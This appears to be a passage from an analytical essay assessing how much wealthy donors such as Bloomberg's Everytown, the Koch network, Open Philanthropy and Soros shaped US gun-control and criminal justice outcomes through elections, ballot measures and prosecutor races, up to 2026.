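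Much of this would have happened without Everytown. Democrats had won every statewide election since 2012 and had gained 15 seats in the lower house in 2017. They needed only two more seats in each chamber for a majority. Donald Trump was unpopular in the suburbs, and a court had redrawn some of the districts in their favour. They finished with 55 of the 100 seats in the lower house, four more than they needed.

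A state Senate seat in the Richmond suburbs shows how much Virginia had changed. According to Lott, Bloomberg spent $2.2 million on two Virginia Senate races in 2015. His side won one but narrowly lost the Richmond seat, and Republicans kept the chamber by a single seat. Four years later, the same Republican lost the Richmond seat by about eight points. Advertising doesn't usually produce a swing that large, and suburban voters were moving towards the Democrats all over the country.

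Everytown's influence on the new majority's agenda is easier to believe than its influence on the election result, though nobody can show that the gun bills would have stalled without the group. Moms Demand Action volunteers had been visiting the legislature for years. In May 2019 a gunman killed 12 people in Virginia Beach, and when Northam called a special session on guns, Republican leaders ended it after 90 minutes. Candidates ran openly on gun control in a state where Democrats had once avoided the subject. New Democratic majorities have many priorities, but this one passed its gun bills within months, even after more than 20,000 armed and unarmed protesters came to Richmond in January 2020.

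The laws survived the next change of power. Republicans won the governorship and the lower house in 2021, but Democrats kept the Senate and blocked repeal. The new governor, Glenn Youngkin, later vetoed dozens of more recent gun bills. *NEW VA ADS, POLLING, ENDORSEMENTS* (2025) describes Everytown's return to Virginia that year as a seven-figure effort. Abigail Spanberger, a former Moms Demand Action volunteer, won the governorship by about 15 points, though 2025 was another year when almost any Democrat would have won.

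In 2020 Everytown tried the same approach in six other states. Ballotpedia quotes its president, John Feinblatt, as saying that it would "expand the winning playbook we developed in Virginia". It promised $20 million for Arizona, Iowa, Minnesota, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Texas, including at least $8 million for Texas. Democrats did not gain a legislative chamber in any of them. Everytown had the same message, volunteers and donors as in Virginia, and more money, which suggests that the approach failed because these states lacked Virginia's political trend.

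### The 2018 midterms

In February 2018, a former student killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Everytown spent $30 million on that year's elections. Moms Demand Action's *Fast Facts on Everytown's 2018 Electoral Strategy* (2018) says more than $20 million went to ten state races and more than $8 million to 16 US House districts.

Everytown's claimed win rate was 81%, with 46 of the 57 House candidates it endorsed having won and three races undecided, compared with 53% for all Democratic candidates, according to KUNC's *After Gun Groups Spend Big, Dozens Of Gun Control Advocates Head To* (2018). But the 53% includes Democrats who ran in districts where their party had no hope of winning, so it is a very easy standard to beat. The NRA, which has the opposite aims, also told Hakim and Shorey that about 80% of its candidates had won.

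The 16 House districts are a harder test because none had a Democratic incumbent running. Everytown's side won 15 of them. However, Everytown's main advertising campaign concentrated on "Red to Blue" districts, as Bach reported in *Everytown for Gun Safety Is Spending $5 Million on Ads to Flip* (2018). The Democratic Party uses "Red to Blue" for the seats it thinks it has the best chance of gaining. Democrats also gained about 40 House seats that year.

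Thirteen of the 15 winners won by more than three points, a larger margin than even an extreme lead in television advertising would explain. On that basis, Everytown could have decided only two of the races: Georgia's 6th district, which Lucy McBath won by one point, and New Jersey's 3rd, which Andy Kim won by slightly more. If it decided both, it spent about $4 million per seat.

McBath's race is the best evidence that the spending worked. She had become an activist for Everytown after a man shot her 17-year-old son in an argument over loud music, and she ran mainly on gun safety. Everytown and Giffords, a group founded by former congresswoman Gabby Giffords, together spent more than $4 million on her race. She won by about 3,300 votes. A local political scientist told KUNC that Stacey Abrams's campaign for governor had helped McBath greatly by raising turnout, so the money may have been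 one of several factors that could each have decided the race.

The volunteers' direct effect on votes was probably small. Moms Demand Action counted more than 1.2 million conversations with voters that year. At Kalla and Broockman's average rate for general elections, about one vote for every 800 contacts, those conversations would have changed about 1,500 votes nationwide. Getting supporters to vote may have worked better than persuasion. Moms Demand Action says it and its partners registered more than 100,000 new voters.

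Guns mattered more to voters in 2018 than in most years, but they were still not the main issue. In a Kaiser Family Foundation poll that KUNC cites, 60% of voters called gun policy "very important" to their choice of candidate, and 15% called it the most important issue. In an early exit poll, about 10% called it the most important issue. Everytown said its own polling showed twice as many single-issue voters for gun safety as for the NRA. Pew's 2013 figures had leaned the other way, so there may have been a real change, but an advocacy group's poll released on election day is weak evidence of how large it was.

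The new House passed a universal background check bill in February 2019, but the Republican Senate never voted on it. The state races did more to change policy. Sisolak's victory in Nevada, where Everytown had invested, made the 2016 ballot measure enforceable.

### The decline of the NRA

Everytown's opponent, the NRA, was getting weaker in these years. Its spending on federal elections fell from more than $55 million in 2016 to about $10 million in 2018, Corbett reports. Republicans still won all three Senate races in which the NRA spent more than $1 million, according to The Trace (2018), a news site that receives grants from Everytown's charity.

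Most of the damage to the NRA came from inside. New York's attorney general sued it in 2020, accusing its leaders of spending its money on private travel and other luxuries. The NRA filed for bankruptcy the next year, but a judge dismissed the case. Its long-time leader, Wayne LaPierre, resigned in January 2024, weeks before a jury found that he had misspent millions. The Trace (2020) quotes an observer who said of the NRA, "Their money is tied up." Everytown put $20 million into federal races in 2020, but the NRA's mismanagement makes it hard to credit Bloomberg with its collapse.

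Gun-rights voters also remained important in Republican primaries despite the NRA's decline. Everytown was winning in Democratic states, but Republican states were loosening their gun laws. By 2024, 29 states let most adults carry a concealed handgun without a permit, up from a handful in 2013.

### The 2022 law and *Bruen*

In May 2022 gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A month later Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, the first major federal gun-control law in almost 30 years. It requires closer background checks on buyers under 21, bars more people convicted of domestic violence from having guns, creates federal crimes for gun trafficking and helps states pay for red-flag programmes. It does not require background checks on all private sales.

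Everytown lists the law among its achievements and mentions $400,000 of advertising, rallies at the Capitol and student walkouts at more than 200 schools. Fifteen Republican senators voted for the bill with all 50 Democrats, compared with four Republicans in 2013. Sandy Hook had been just as shocking as Uvalde, so a massacre alone doesn't explain the difference.

The 2022 bill probably won more votes mostly because it was narrower. Manchin and Toomey had asked senators to regulate sales between ordinary gun owners, and the 2022 negotiators left that out. Few of the 15 Republicans who voted yes faced voters that year, since four were retiring and only two of the others were up for election in November. The NRA opposed the bill but had less power to punish them. Everytown's years of organising may have helped by making inaction look politically risky, but its $400,000 advertising campaign cannot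 account for much of the 11-vote difference between the two Senate results.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was one of the four main negotiators. Everytown had spent nearly $4 million supporting his Democratic opponent in the 2020 Senate race, which Tillis won by less than two points. His opponent would presumably have voted for the bill too, but a Democrat could not have persuaded Republicans to vote for it. Donors who work only through one party can end up spending money to defeat people whose help they later need.

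On 23 June 2022, the day the Senate passed the bill, the Supreme Court decided *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. It ruled six to three that the Constitution protects a right to carry a handgun in public, striking down New York's strict permit law and endangering similar laws in several other states. It also told judges to uphold a gun law only if it fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. Opponents then used that test to challenge magazine limits, age limits and other laws that gun-safety groups had spent years winning. The court eased the test in 2024, when it upheld a ban on guns for people under domestic-violence restraining orders.

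Trump had appointed three of the six justices in the *Bruen* majority. The NRA spent about $30 million to elect him in 2016, and its spokeswoman told Hakim and Shorey that its involvement in the 2018 Senate races was meant to get sympathetic judges confirmed. Trump won three decisive states by less than a point each in 2016, so the NRA's money could have changed the result, as could many other factors. If it did, that money helped the NRA's cause more than anything Bloomberg paid for helped his, because *Bruen* constrained the gun laws of every state.

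### State laws and spending up to 2026

The state victories continued where Democrats had full control. In 2022 they won both chambers in Michigan and gained a one-seat majority in Minnesota's Senate, and both states adopted wider background checks and red-flag laws in 2023. According to Kelly's memo, four Moms Demand Action volunteers won seats in the Minnesota Senate. The closest race for the chamber was decided by 321 votes, so Minnesota is one place where modest help from volunteers or donors could have produced a law.

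Everytown reports that in 2026 Colorado's governor signed a law on 3D-printed guns and Minnesota's Senate voted to ban assault weapons. At the federal level, however, the agency that regulates guns announced more than 30 changes to loosen its rules in April alone, according to Everytown's *What the 2026 Midterms Mean for Gun Safety* (Kozub, 2026). Everytown set out to win the US House and legislative chambers in five states.

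By the end of August, the political committees of Everytown, Giffords and Brady, another gun-control group, had raised nearly $18.8 million, compared with $5.8 million for three leading gun-rights groups. Huffman (2026) quotes these figures from The Reload, a gun-policy news site, in *Gun Control Groups are Outspending Us Over Three to One*. In late October, the gun-rights writer Tom Knighton reported in *Bloomberg Pumps More Cash Into Everytown As Group Spends Big in Midterms* (2026) that Bloomberg had given Everytown $22 million for midterm advertising.

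Everytown spent $10 million on a joint campaign with the House Democrats' main super PAC to support candidates who had volunteered for Moms Demand Action. The advertisements were about "public safety" in general, as Solender (2026) reports in *Gun safety groups jump into midterms with $10 million assist for Democrats*. One included promises to secure the border, hire more police officers and keep illegal guns and fentanyl off the streets. As with Steyer's abortion advertisements in 2014, a win would put allies in office without showing politicians that voters care about gun safety.

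Democrats took both houses of Congress in November. Brady announced that "gun violence prevention majorities" and more than 100 of its endorsed candidates had won. Knighton (2026), in *No, Midterms Don't Signal Waning Influence for 'Gun Lobby'*, attributed the result to the cost of living. He has an interest in saying so, but Everytown's choice of advertisements suggests that it did not expect guns to decide the election either.

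The new majorities can block a bill, sought by gun-rights groups, that would make every state honour concealed-carry permits from other states. Passing a background-check bill is much harder. It would need 60 votes in the Senate, unless Democrats change that rule, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

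## Criminal justice: bipartisan laws and ballot measures

In December 2018 the US Senate voted 87 to 12 to shorten some federal prison terms. Thirty-eight Republicans voted yes, more than twice as many as supported the 2022 gun law. Charles Koch and George Soros, who usually back opposite sides in politics, had both funded groups that wanted fewer people in prison. Reform donors also won ballot measures in several states by wide margins, but legislators or voters later cut back three of the best known.

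### What each side wanted

The number of federal prisoners rose from about 25,000 in 1980 to 186,000 in 2017 (Hopwood 2019, *The Effort to Reform the Federal Criminal Justice System*), and state prisons and local jails held far more people. Donors and advocates objected for different reasons. Soros's Open Society and the ACLU opposed mass imprisonment, especially of black Americans. Koch and other libertarians saw prisons as an expensive failure of big government. Koch also wanted to require prosecutors to prove criminal intent in more federal cases, which some liberals suspected would mainly protect companies. Evangelicals such as Charles Colson, a Nixon aide who had gone to prison over Watergate, argued for less imprisonment and more help for people leaving prison. New America traces the later consensus to people like these, who worked for years with almost no hope of success.

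In February 2015 several of the donors publicly joined to fund a new group, the Coalition for Public Safety. They included Koch Industries, the Ford and MacArthur foundations, and Laura and John Arnold, whose fortune came from energy trading. The coalition's partners ranged from the ACLU to FreedomWorks, a Tea Party group. It planned to spend more than $5 million, according to The Hill's *Kochs, liberal groups team up on criminal justice reform*.

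Two couples with Facebook fortunes gave much larger sums. Open Philanthropy, funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, hired its first criminal justice specialist in 2015. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), owned by Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave $143 million to justice reform groups in the few years after 2017. In 2021 it committed another $350 million to a new grant-maker, the Just Trust, according to Inside Philanthropy's *CZI’s Justice Reform Spinoff Has Ambitious Goals*.

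Dagan and Teles, in *Prison break*, attribute the conservatives' change of mind largely to Republicans' growing distrust of government, the involvement of evangelicals and the fading value of "tough on crime" as a campaign message. They give only a small part to the common explanation that the 2008 recession left states short of money for prisons. Conservatives also needed someone they trusted to tell them that reform was a conservative position. Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016) describes how activists, think tanks and funders spent twenty years building those relationships.

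Falling crime made it easier for the parties to agree. The violent crime rate roughly halved between 1991 and 2014, so a Republican who voted for shorter sentences was giving up a tough-on-crime message that had already lost much of its force. National Affairs' *Conservatives and Criminal Justice* argues that alliances of this kind work only where neither party's core supporters hold entrenched positions and a party's stance on the issue doesn't affect how it does in elections. Those conditions rule out the environment, for example, and they mean that a rise in crime could break the alliance on criminal justice.

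The Kochs' commitment had limits too. Lavender pointed out in *What's Up with the Koch Brothers and Criminal Justice Reform?* that they had strongly backed some of the leading Republican opponents of reform. Their network had just announced a budget of $889 million for the two years up to the 2016 elections, and a share of a $5 million coalition was very small by comparison.

### The First Step Act

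A bipartisan sentencing bill stalled in the Senate between 2015 and 2018. Reformers expected worse after the 2016 election, because Donald Trump had campaigned on law and order and chose Jeff Sessions, a long-standing opponent of reform, as attorney general.

But Trump's son-in-law and adviser, Jared Kushner, whose father had been in federal prison, pushed for a bill inside the White House while the Justice Department fought it. In May 2018 the House voted 360 to 59 for a version that covered prison conditions and early release but not sentencing. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, insisted on adding sentencing changes. All 12 senators who voted against the resulting bill were Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate approves bipartisan criminal justice overhaul* (2018). Trump signed the First Step Act on 21 December.

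On the right, Right on Crime, the American Conservative Union Foundation and Koch's organisations lobbied for reform. The ACLU and other liberal groups had campaigned for it for years, and smaller groups such as FAMM, which opposes mandatory minimum sentences, worked with whichever party held the White House. Hakeem Jeffries, the lead Democratic sponsor in the House, called the alliance "an incredible coalition of the unusual suspects" (Politico, *House clears Trump-backed criminal justice reform*, 2018).

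Hopwood, who became a lawyer after ten years in federal prison for bank robbery, took part in this effort as a FAMM board member and informal White House adviser. He credits the groups with giving members of Congress the political cover to vote yes. But he doubts that they got the sentencing changes added, even though many on the left had refused to support the bill without them. He thinks the White House agreed to the changes because Grassley had got Trump's judges confirmed and could ask for something in return. Hopwood had good reason to exaggerate the advocates' influence, which makes his doubt more credible. The donors probably made it safer for Republicans to support reform, but the bill passed in 2018 largely because Kushner and Grassley wanted it.

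The law cut the mandatory sentence for a third serious drug offence from life to 25 years and let judges go below the minimum in more cases. It also extended a 2010 reduction in crack cocaine penalties to people sentenced before then. Eligible prisoners can earn ten days of credit towards an earlier move to supervised release, a halfway house or home confinement for every 30 days they take part in approved programmes.

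By January 2024, 44,673 people had left federal prison under the Act (Bhati, *First Step Act*, 2024). Most would eventually have been released anyway, so time served is a better measure of the law's effect. A second study by Bhati, reported in Criminal Legal News, found that people released under the Act in 2023 had served 82.1% of their sentences, compared with 89.7% for similar people before it. On a five-year sentence, that difference is a little under five months. If we roughly assume that all 44,673 had five-year sentences and served that much less, the law reduced their time in prison by about 17,000 years in total.

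So far, 9.7% of the people released under the Act have been rearrested or returned to prison. Bhati estimates that the figure would have been 21.5% for earlier prisoners with the same risk scores and time since release. He warns that this does not show the law reduced reoffending. The two groups may differ in other ways, the pandemic disrupted policing, and only about 54% of those released had completed a programme. But the figures make it hard to argue that the releases caused a crime wave.

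The First Step Act covered only federal prisoners, who are less than a tenth of the national total (Democracy Now!'s *Congress Touts First Step Act as Criminal Justice Victory* (2018)). GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by Congress's watchdog, found that prison officials generally counted the credits prisoners earned under the Act towards supervised release, but often not towards halfway houses or home confinement. Of 29,934 people who became eligible in the last nine months of 2024, 71% did not get all the credit they had earned towards those transfers (BOP Reform's *Earned, Not Applied* (2026), citing the audit).

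### Three ballot measures that didn't last

| Measure | Main donors | Money for | Money against | "Yes" vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Proposition 47 (2014), to make drug possession and minor theft misdemeanours | Open Society, the ACLU, the conservative businessman B. Wayne Hughes Jr. | About $11 million | About $0.5 million | 60% |
| Florida Amendment 4 (2018), to let most people vote after completing a felony sentence | The ACLU and other national advocacy groups | More than $25 million | Almost none | 65% |
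| Oregon Measure 110 (2020), to end criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs | Drug Policy Action, CZI | About $6 million | Under $0.2 million | 58% |

The advertising probably decided none of these votes. California's and Oregon's measures won by 19 and 17 points. Florida's needed 60% and beat that by more than four points, compared with the average effect of about three points that Kalla and Broockman found. Money mattered more at the start, when Florida's campaign had to collect more than 766,000 valid signatures. Reform donors lost in Ohio on the day Florida passed Amendment 4. Ohio voters rejected, by 63% to 37%, a measure to make drug possession a misdemeanour, although Hopwood notes that Facebook's founders were among its backers.

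Proposition 47 achieved many of its goals. Fewer people went to prison and jail, and the state spent the savings on treatment and crime prevention. In 2018 the Public Policy Institute of California found no sign that the measure had increased violent crime, but some evidence that it had increased theft. The theft rate was about 9% higher than in comparable states, mostly because of car break-ins.

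In 2020, 62% of California voters rejected an attempt to toughen the 2014 law. Shoplifting rose after the pandemic, and videos of store thefts spread widely. In 2024 Walmart, Target and Home Depot helped fund Proposition 36, which passed with 68% of the vote. Prosecutors can now charge a felony for a theft of any value if the person has two earlier theft convictions, and the measure has similar rules for repeated drug possession. A first theft worth less than $950 is still a misdemeanour, so part of the 2014 law remains in force.

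In California, the policy itself was mainly at fault. Under Proposition 47, someone could steal $900 of goods again and again and usually face only misdemeanours. Reformers could have included an exception for repeat thieves in 2014 without giving up much, and it would have removed their opponents' best argument. Legislators couldn't easily add one later, because toughening a law passed by voters generally requires voters' approval.

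Florida's amendment was popular but poorly drafted. It restored the vote after "completion of all terms of sentence". In 2019 the Republican legislature decided that this included court fines, fees and restitution, which hundreds of thousands of people still owed, and a federal appeals court upheld the law in 2020. The legislature's reading was plausible, since the campaign's own lawyer had told Florida's Supreme Court in 2017 that the phrase covered such payments. Explicitly excluding debts might have lost some votes, but the amendment cleared the threshold for passage by more than four points. Michael Bloomberg later helped raise about $16 million to pay the debts of some 32,000 people, or about $500 each.

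Oregon's measure had problems with its design and timing. In February 2021, police stopped arresting people for drug possession and began giving them a $100 ticket, which recipients could cancel by calling a health hotline. Most ignored the ticket, and state auditors counted 119 calls in the first 15 months. Most of the treatment money did not reach providers until the second half of 2022, so for well over a year Oregonians saw more public drug use and little new treatment.

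Researchers disagree about whether the measure increased overdose deaths. The economist Noah Spencer estimated in 2023 that it caused 182 additional deaths in its first year. A 2024 study led by Michael Zoorob found no link after accounting for fentanyl, which reached Oregon at about the same time. Zoorob's finding is more convincing because fentanyl raised deaths wherever it spread, including in states that still arrested drug users. While the question was still unsettled, wealthy Oregonians, including Nike co-founder Phil Knight, funded preparations for a new ballot measure, and in 2024 the legislature made possession a crime again.

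The campaign was partly to blame. Nearly all its money came from outside Oregon, and it won with almost no organised opposition, so its backers never had to find local police chiefs, mayors or Republicans who would later defend the law. The First Step Act had such defenders, including the president who signed it. But this only partly explains why it lasted, because a few months off a prison sentence attracts much less attention than drug use on the street.

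### Open Philanthropy's bet

Open Philanthropy chose causes by estimating how much good each dollar would do, so outsiders could judge its criminal justice grants by its own standard. It valued each year of prison avoided at $50,000 and wanted at least a hundredfold return, so it would pay up to $500 to spare someone a year in prison. Over six years it made hundreds of grants totaling more than $130 million.

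In November 2021 Open Philanthropy moved the programme and its staff to a new organisation, Just Impact, with about $50 million (later given as $52 million) for three and a half years. In *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, Robinson and Berger (2021) explained that the best global aid charities could do more good per dollar than programmes for people in rich countries. They also praised the team for attracting other major donors and contributing to "some notable wins", and thought it would raise money more easily on its own. They did not estimate how many years of imprisonment the grants had prevented.

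Nuño Sempere, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, tried to estimate the programme's value in June 2022. Sempere, in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, counted $199.6 million in grants from 2013 to 2021. Most of the difference from $130 million is probably the money for Just Impact. He measured benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in good health, and modelled a campaign to transform the whole American prison system:

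| Assumption | Range |
|---|---|
| People in prison | 1.5–2.5 million |
| Reduction if the campaign succeeds | 25–75% |
| QALYs lost per year in prison | 0.2–6 |
| Years by which the campaign brings reform forward | 5–50 |
| Chance of success | 1–10% |
| Share of the credit due to the donors | 50–100% |
| Cost | $2–20 billion |

Multiplying the first six rows gives the expected benefit. With a middle value from each range (about 1.9 million people, 43%, 1.1 QALYs, 16 years, 3.2% and 71%), the benefit is roughly 325,000 QALYs. Dividing a middle cost of $6.3 billion by that gives about $19,000 per QALY, which matches Sempere's median.

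Sempere's first headline figure was an average of $76,000 per QALY. Commenters objected that averaging the cost per QALY across scenarios gives too much weight to scenarios where reform achieves almost nothing. He added a corrected figure of $8,160, which divides the average cost by the average benefit. The same method gives $245 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and $690 for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. On these numbers, prison reform costs about 33 times as much per QALY as bed nets.

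Sempere and Open Philanthropy agreed that bed nets were better value, but the multiple of 33 is much less certain than that ranking. Sempere guessed the chance of success and the cost, and he called his approach "dwelling on the negatives". His main model leaves out the money governments save on prisons, any crimes by people released early and any political backlash. Chloe Cockburn, who ran the programme, said in 2020 that Open Philanthropy itself estimated it to be about a quarter as valuable as the top global health charities. Sempere got a similar ratio when he modelled a narrower goal, closing New York's Rikers Island jail, at $837 per QALY. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the grants were more like a campaign to close one jail or an attempt to change the whole system.

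Sempere's criticism of the timing is stronger. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that the top global health charities were becoming harder to beat, yet by his count it put about $100 million more into criminal justice afterwards, including the money for Just Impact. He suggested that inertia, the awkwardness of ending a colleague's programme and the funders' own politics might explain this, but said this was speculation. Staff he spoke to said the original decision to fund criminal justice was based on early cost estimates, the value of learning about a new field and the chance to influence other people's money. Winding down gradually is reasonable when grantees depend on one funder, but $100 million was about half the total, which is a lot to spend after finding a better use for the money.

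The comparison with bed nets is irrelevant to a donor who specifically wants fewer Americans in prison. That donor needs to know which grants kept people out of prison, and neither Sempere nor Open Philanthropy measured that.

### The alliance in 2026

The alliance still exists, but it has less money and faces a less friendly federal government. In *2027 Could Be a Breakthrough Year for Criminal Justice Reform*, Marton (2026) calls its federal branch the most effective coalition he has worked with as a progressive non-profit leader. He credits it with a 2024 prison oversight law and the defeat of many harmful bills, and says conservatives helped restrain White House officials who wanted to use crime as a political issue.

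The First Step Act remains in force, and officials have recently done more to carry it out. In September 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons set up an office to manage the law (Federal Bureau of Prisons, 2026). *First Step Act implementation tweaks get closer to the law's intent* (Eren and Dershowitz, 2026) reports that in October the bureau loosened its limits on when and where prisoners can earn credits.

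In May 2026, however, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that people serving sentences under older, harsher laws cannot use the gap between those sentences and today's as grounds for compassionate release. About a dozen people whom judges had already freed could go back to prison. One is Patrick Smith, who served 13 years of a life sentence for a drug conspiracy and went home in 2024. A White House official said Trump was still proud of the Act, while his Justice Department was arguing in court that Smith's release was no longer valid (Whitehurst 2026, *A freed man faces life back in prison*).

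Most of the activity is now in the states. The Vera Institute of Justice's *State-Level Criminal Justice Progress in 2026* counts 425 reform laws in 45 states and Washington, DC, 28% of them in states run by Republicans. Vera campaigns for reform, and its count weights minor and major changes equally. Vera also reports that Iowa, Kansas and Missouri passed sentencing laws that will increase their prison populations for years. Some conservatives want to go further. In *Career criminals roaming free is even a problem in deep-red Texas*, Faria (2026) called for a national movement to undo the past decade's reforms.

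The Just Trust has tried to keep Republicans involved. It gave $500,000 to help start the Adams Project, which lobbies only conservatives, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Over $83 Million Out the Door in Eighteen Months*. But CZI planned for the trust to last only five years from 2021. The MacArthur Foundation's programme to reduce the use of jails also ends in 2026 (CUNY ISLG, *Safety and Justice Challenge 2025 Research Year-in-Review*). One New York non-profit closed in 2025 after the Justice Department cancelled its grants. Its leader said private donors had already begun to pull back from racial justice work (Roll Call, *With Justice grants rescinded, nonprofit will shut down*, 2025).

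Marton hopes the new Democratic Congress will revive the EQUAL Act, which would end the difference between federal sentences for crack and powder cocaine. Eleven Republican senators supported it when it last came close to passing. That many Republicans and a united Democratic majority could overcome a filibuster, but the bill would still need Trump's signature.

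## Criminal justice: prosecutor elections

George Soros also tried to reduce imprisonment without changing the law. From about 2015, he funded campaigns to elect district attorneys, the local officials who decide which crimes to charge in most American counties. A new district attorney can immediately stop charging people for minor drug possession, but her successor can reverse that policy just as quickly.

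### Why district attorneys

Even Hogan, a hostile critic and former district attorney from the Philadelphia suburbs, thinks Soros judged the office correctly. *George Soros’ Bad Bet on Progressive Prosecutors* (Hogan, 2023) explains that evidence rules, preliminary hearings and appeals restrain a prosecutor who brings a case, while almost nothing restrains one who declines to. Hogan notes that prosecutors had traditionally made this choice case by case, but no obvious rule stopped them from declining to prosecute whole categories of crime.

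The elections had also attracted little competition. The Prosecutors and Politics Project's *National Study of Prosecutor Elections* (2026), a non-partisan count from the University of North Carolina, found that only 23% of prosecutor elections between 2020 and 2024 gave voters a choice of candidates, and only 8% of incumbents who ran again lost. The largest offices were more competitive. In districts with more than a million people, 68% of incumbents who ran again had an opponent. But a quarter of the population lives in 31 of the roughly 2,300 districts, so a donor could hope to change charging policy for tens of millions of people by winning a few dozen races. Many of these races were Democratic primaries with low turnout and little-known candidates, where advertising tends to have more effect.

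Spending in small jurisdictions was tiny by national standards. Bangor Daily News (2022) reported that Maine's district attorney campaigns had spent $464,000 in total since 2010. About three weeks before the 2022 Democratic primary in Cumberland County, a Soros committee began advertising for the challenger, Jackie Sartoris. Davis Vanguard's *Soros-Backed PAC Spending Reshapes District Attorney Races Nationwide* (2025) reports that the committee spent $384,000, five times what she and the incumbent had raised combined. Sartoris won the primary and ran unopposed in November.

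Other wealthy donors joined Soros in the larger races, especially in California. Real Justice PAC, which the activist Shaun King founded with veterans of Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, supported many similar candidates but relied more on volunteers.

### How much, and how often it worked

No public agency totals this spending, which is scattered across state and local filings. The Washington Post published the best count of races in 2025. According to Davis Vanguard's summary of it, Soros-linked money went into more than 60 district attorney campaigns in a decade, and Soros's side won 77% of them.

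The totals for Soros's spending come mostly from his opponents. *Rise of the Soros “Prosecutors”* (2022), from the conservative Capital Research Center, cites the center's earlier count of at least $29 million. *Justice for Sale* (2022), from the Law Enforcement Legal Defense Fund, which defends police officers, puts the total above $40 million. The fund later raised its estimate to at least $50 million as of January 2024. These totals are plausible, since The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) had already counted about $10 million by May 2017. Dividing $50 million by 60 races gives roughly $800,000 per race.

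The Fund's claim that there were 75 "Soros-backed" prosecutors is much less reliable. The Fund could confirm campaign money for only about 40 of them. It counted the others because they had joined trips or conferences sponsored by Soros-funded groups and signed those groups' public statements. Smith and Stimson called Marilyn Mosby of Baltimore "Soros-backed", either in *Soros’ Claim About Leftist Prosecutors Is Big Lie* (2022) or in earlier work, and a Soros representative objected because Soros had never contributed directly to her campaign.

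The Fund may also have counted one gift twice. It credits Soros-funded groups with $1,259,000 for Larry Krasner's 2021 re-election campaign in Philadelphia, but campaign filings show Soros giving $259,000 to the committee that supported Krasner. The $1 million difference equals the amount Soros gave in May 2021 to Color of Change PAC, a racial-justice committee, according to *Trump's attacks on Manhattan DA Alvin Bragg's backing by George Soros* (Sherman, 2023). The Fund also counts money from Color of Change PAC towards Bragg's campaign in Manhattan.

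Sympathetic accounts contain errors too. Filter's *Larry Krasner Beats Primary Challenger Organically, in Good Sign for Reformers* states that all but one of Soros's candidates won between 2015 and 2019. But in 2019 a Soros committee spent $952,886 on a losing challenger in Monroe County, New York, according to WXXI News's review of the committee's filings.

Most incumbents have no opponent, so comparing Soros's 77% win rate with the 8% of incumbents who lose makes his record look more impressive than it is. About 500 of the 2,659 incumbents who ran between 2020 and 2024 had an opponent, and 217 of those lost, a little over 40%. Soros also supported incumbents and candidates for open seats, who win more easily than challengers. His record still looks better than average, though he could choose his races.

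An earlier study by the same North Carolina researchers found that challengers won 62% of the time when they raised more than the incumbent and 20% of the time when they raised less, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *National groups flooding local prosecutor races with money*. This comparison does not measure the effect of money either, because strong challengers attract donations and the study left out independent spending of the kind Soros paid for.

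### Philadelphia, 2017

Krasner, a civil-rights lawyer who had never been a prosecutor, ran in a seven-candidate Democratic primary after the incumbent, Seth Williams, decided not to seek re-election. Soros's committee spent $1,669,013 supporting him, more than five times the $318,196 his own campaign spent, according to WHYY's *Soros put nearly $1.7 million in Philly DA’s race*. That was nearly 30% of all the spending in the race.

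Turnout was about 17%, and Krasner received 59,000 of the 155,000 votes, or 38%. Mark Dent calculated for the news site Billy Penn that combined spending came to $33 per vote he received. Hogan points out that less than 7% of eligible voters had chosen the city's next district attorney, because the Democratic nominee almost always wins there.

Krasner finished about 28,000 votes ahead of the runner-up, Joe Khan. If Soros's advertising decided the race, it must have won him at least 14,000 votes if all of them would otherwise have gone to Khan, or about 28,000 if none would have. That is between a quarter and a half of Krasner's total. Such a large effect would be impossible in a Senate election but is conceivable in a crowded primary where most voters knew nothing about the candidates.

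Krasner could not have won on money alone. Michael Untermeyer spent $1.6 million, mostly his own, and finished fifth with 12,700 votes. Krasner also had the support of unions and progressive groups, and the Working Families Party, a left-wing organisation, knocked on 70,000 doors for him. Soros's money probably helped mainly by making an unusual candidate familiar to voters already open to his ideas.

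Krasner's later campaigns support this view. Soros's giving fell to $259,000 in 2021 and to nothing in 2025, but Krasner won both primaries easily. As an incumbent, he no longer needed Soros's money to become known to voters.

### What the new prosecutors did

Krasner had promised to stop seeking death sentences, to stop jailing people because they couldn't afford bail, and to ignore low-level drug crimes. In Chicago, Kim Foxx raised the threshold at which her office would normally charge shoplifting as a felony from $300 to $1,000 of stolen goods. According to KQED, George Gascón in Los Angeles told his staff not to seek many of the extra years that California law allows for certain crimes, not to send teenagers to adult court, and not to argue against release at parole hearings. Rachael Rollins, who took office in Boston in 2019, adopted a policy of not prosecuting non-violent misdemeanours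 by default.

Such policies could raise or lower crime. *Prosecutorial Reform and Local Crime Rates* (Agan, Doleac and colleagues, 2026) explains that prosecuting someone for a minor offence may disrupt their life and make them more likely to reoffend, but that leniency may weaken deterrence and leave people free to offend again.

The strongest evidence for the reformers comes from Boston and its neighbouring towns, where Agan, Doleac and Harvey (2021) studied what happened to people after prosecutors dropped their non-violent misdemeanour cases. Dropped cases are usually weaker or less serious, so comparing them directly with prosecuted ones would be misleading. The study instead used the fact that some assistant prosecutors were more lenient than others. Chance largely determined which of them handled a defendant's first hearing, so similar people received different treatment, much as in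 an experiment.

For defendants whose cases could have gone either way, non-prosecution reduced the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 53% and the number of new complaints by 60%. The effect was largest for people with no criminal record, which suggests that avoiding a first record matters. The 67,553 cases in the sample dated from 2004 to 2018, before Rollins took office (Dorchester Reporter, 2021), but the researchers found similar benefits from her policy.

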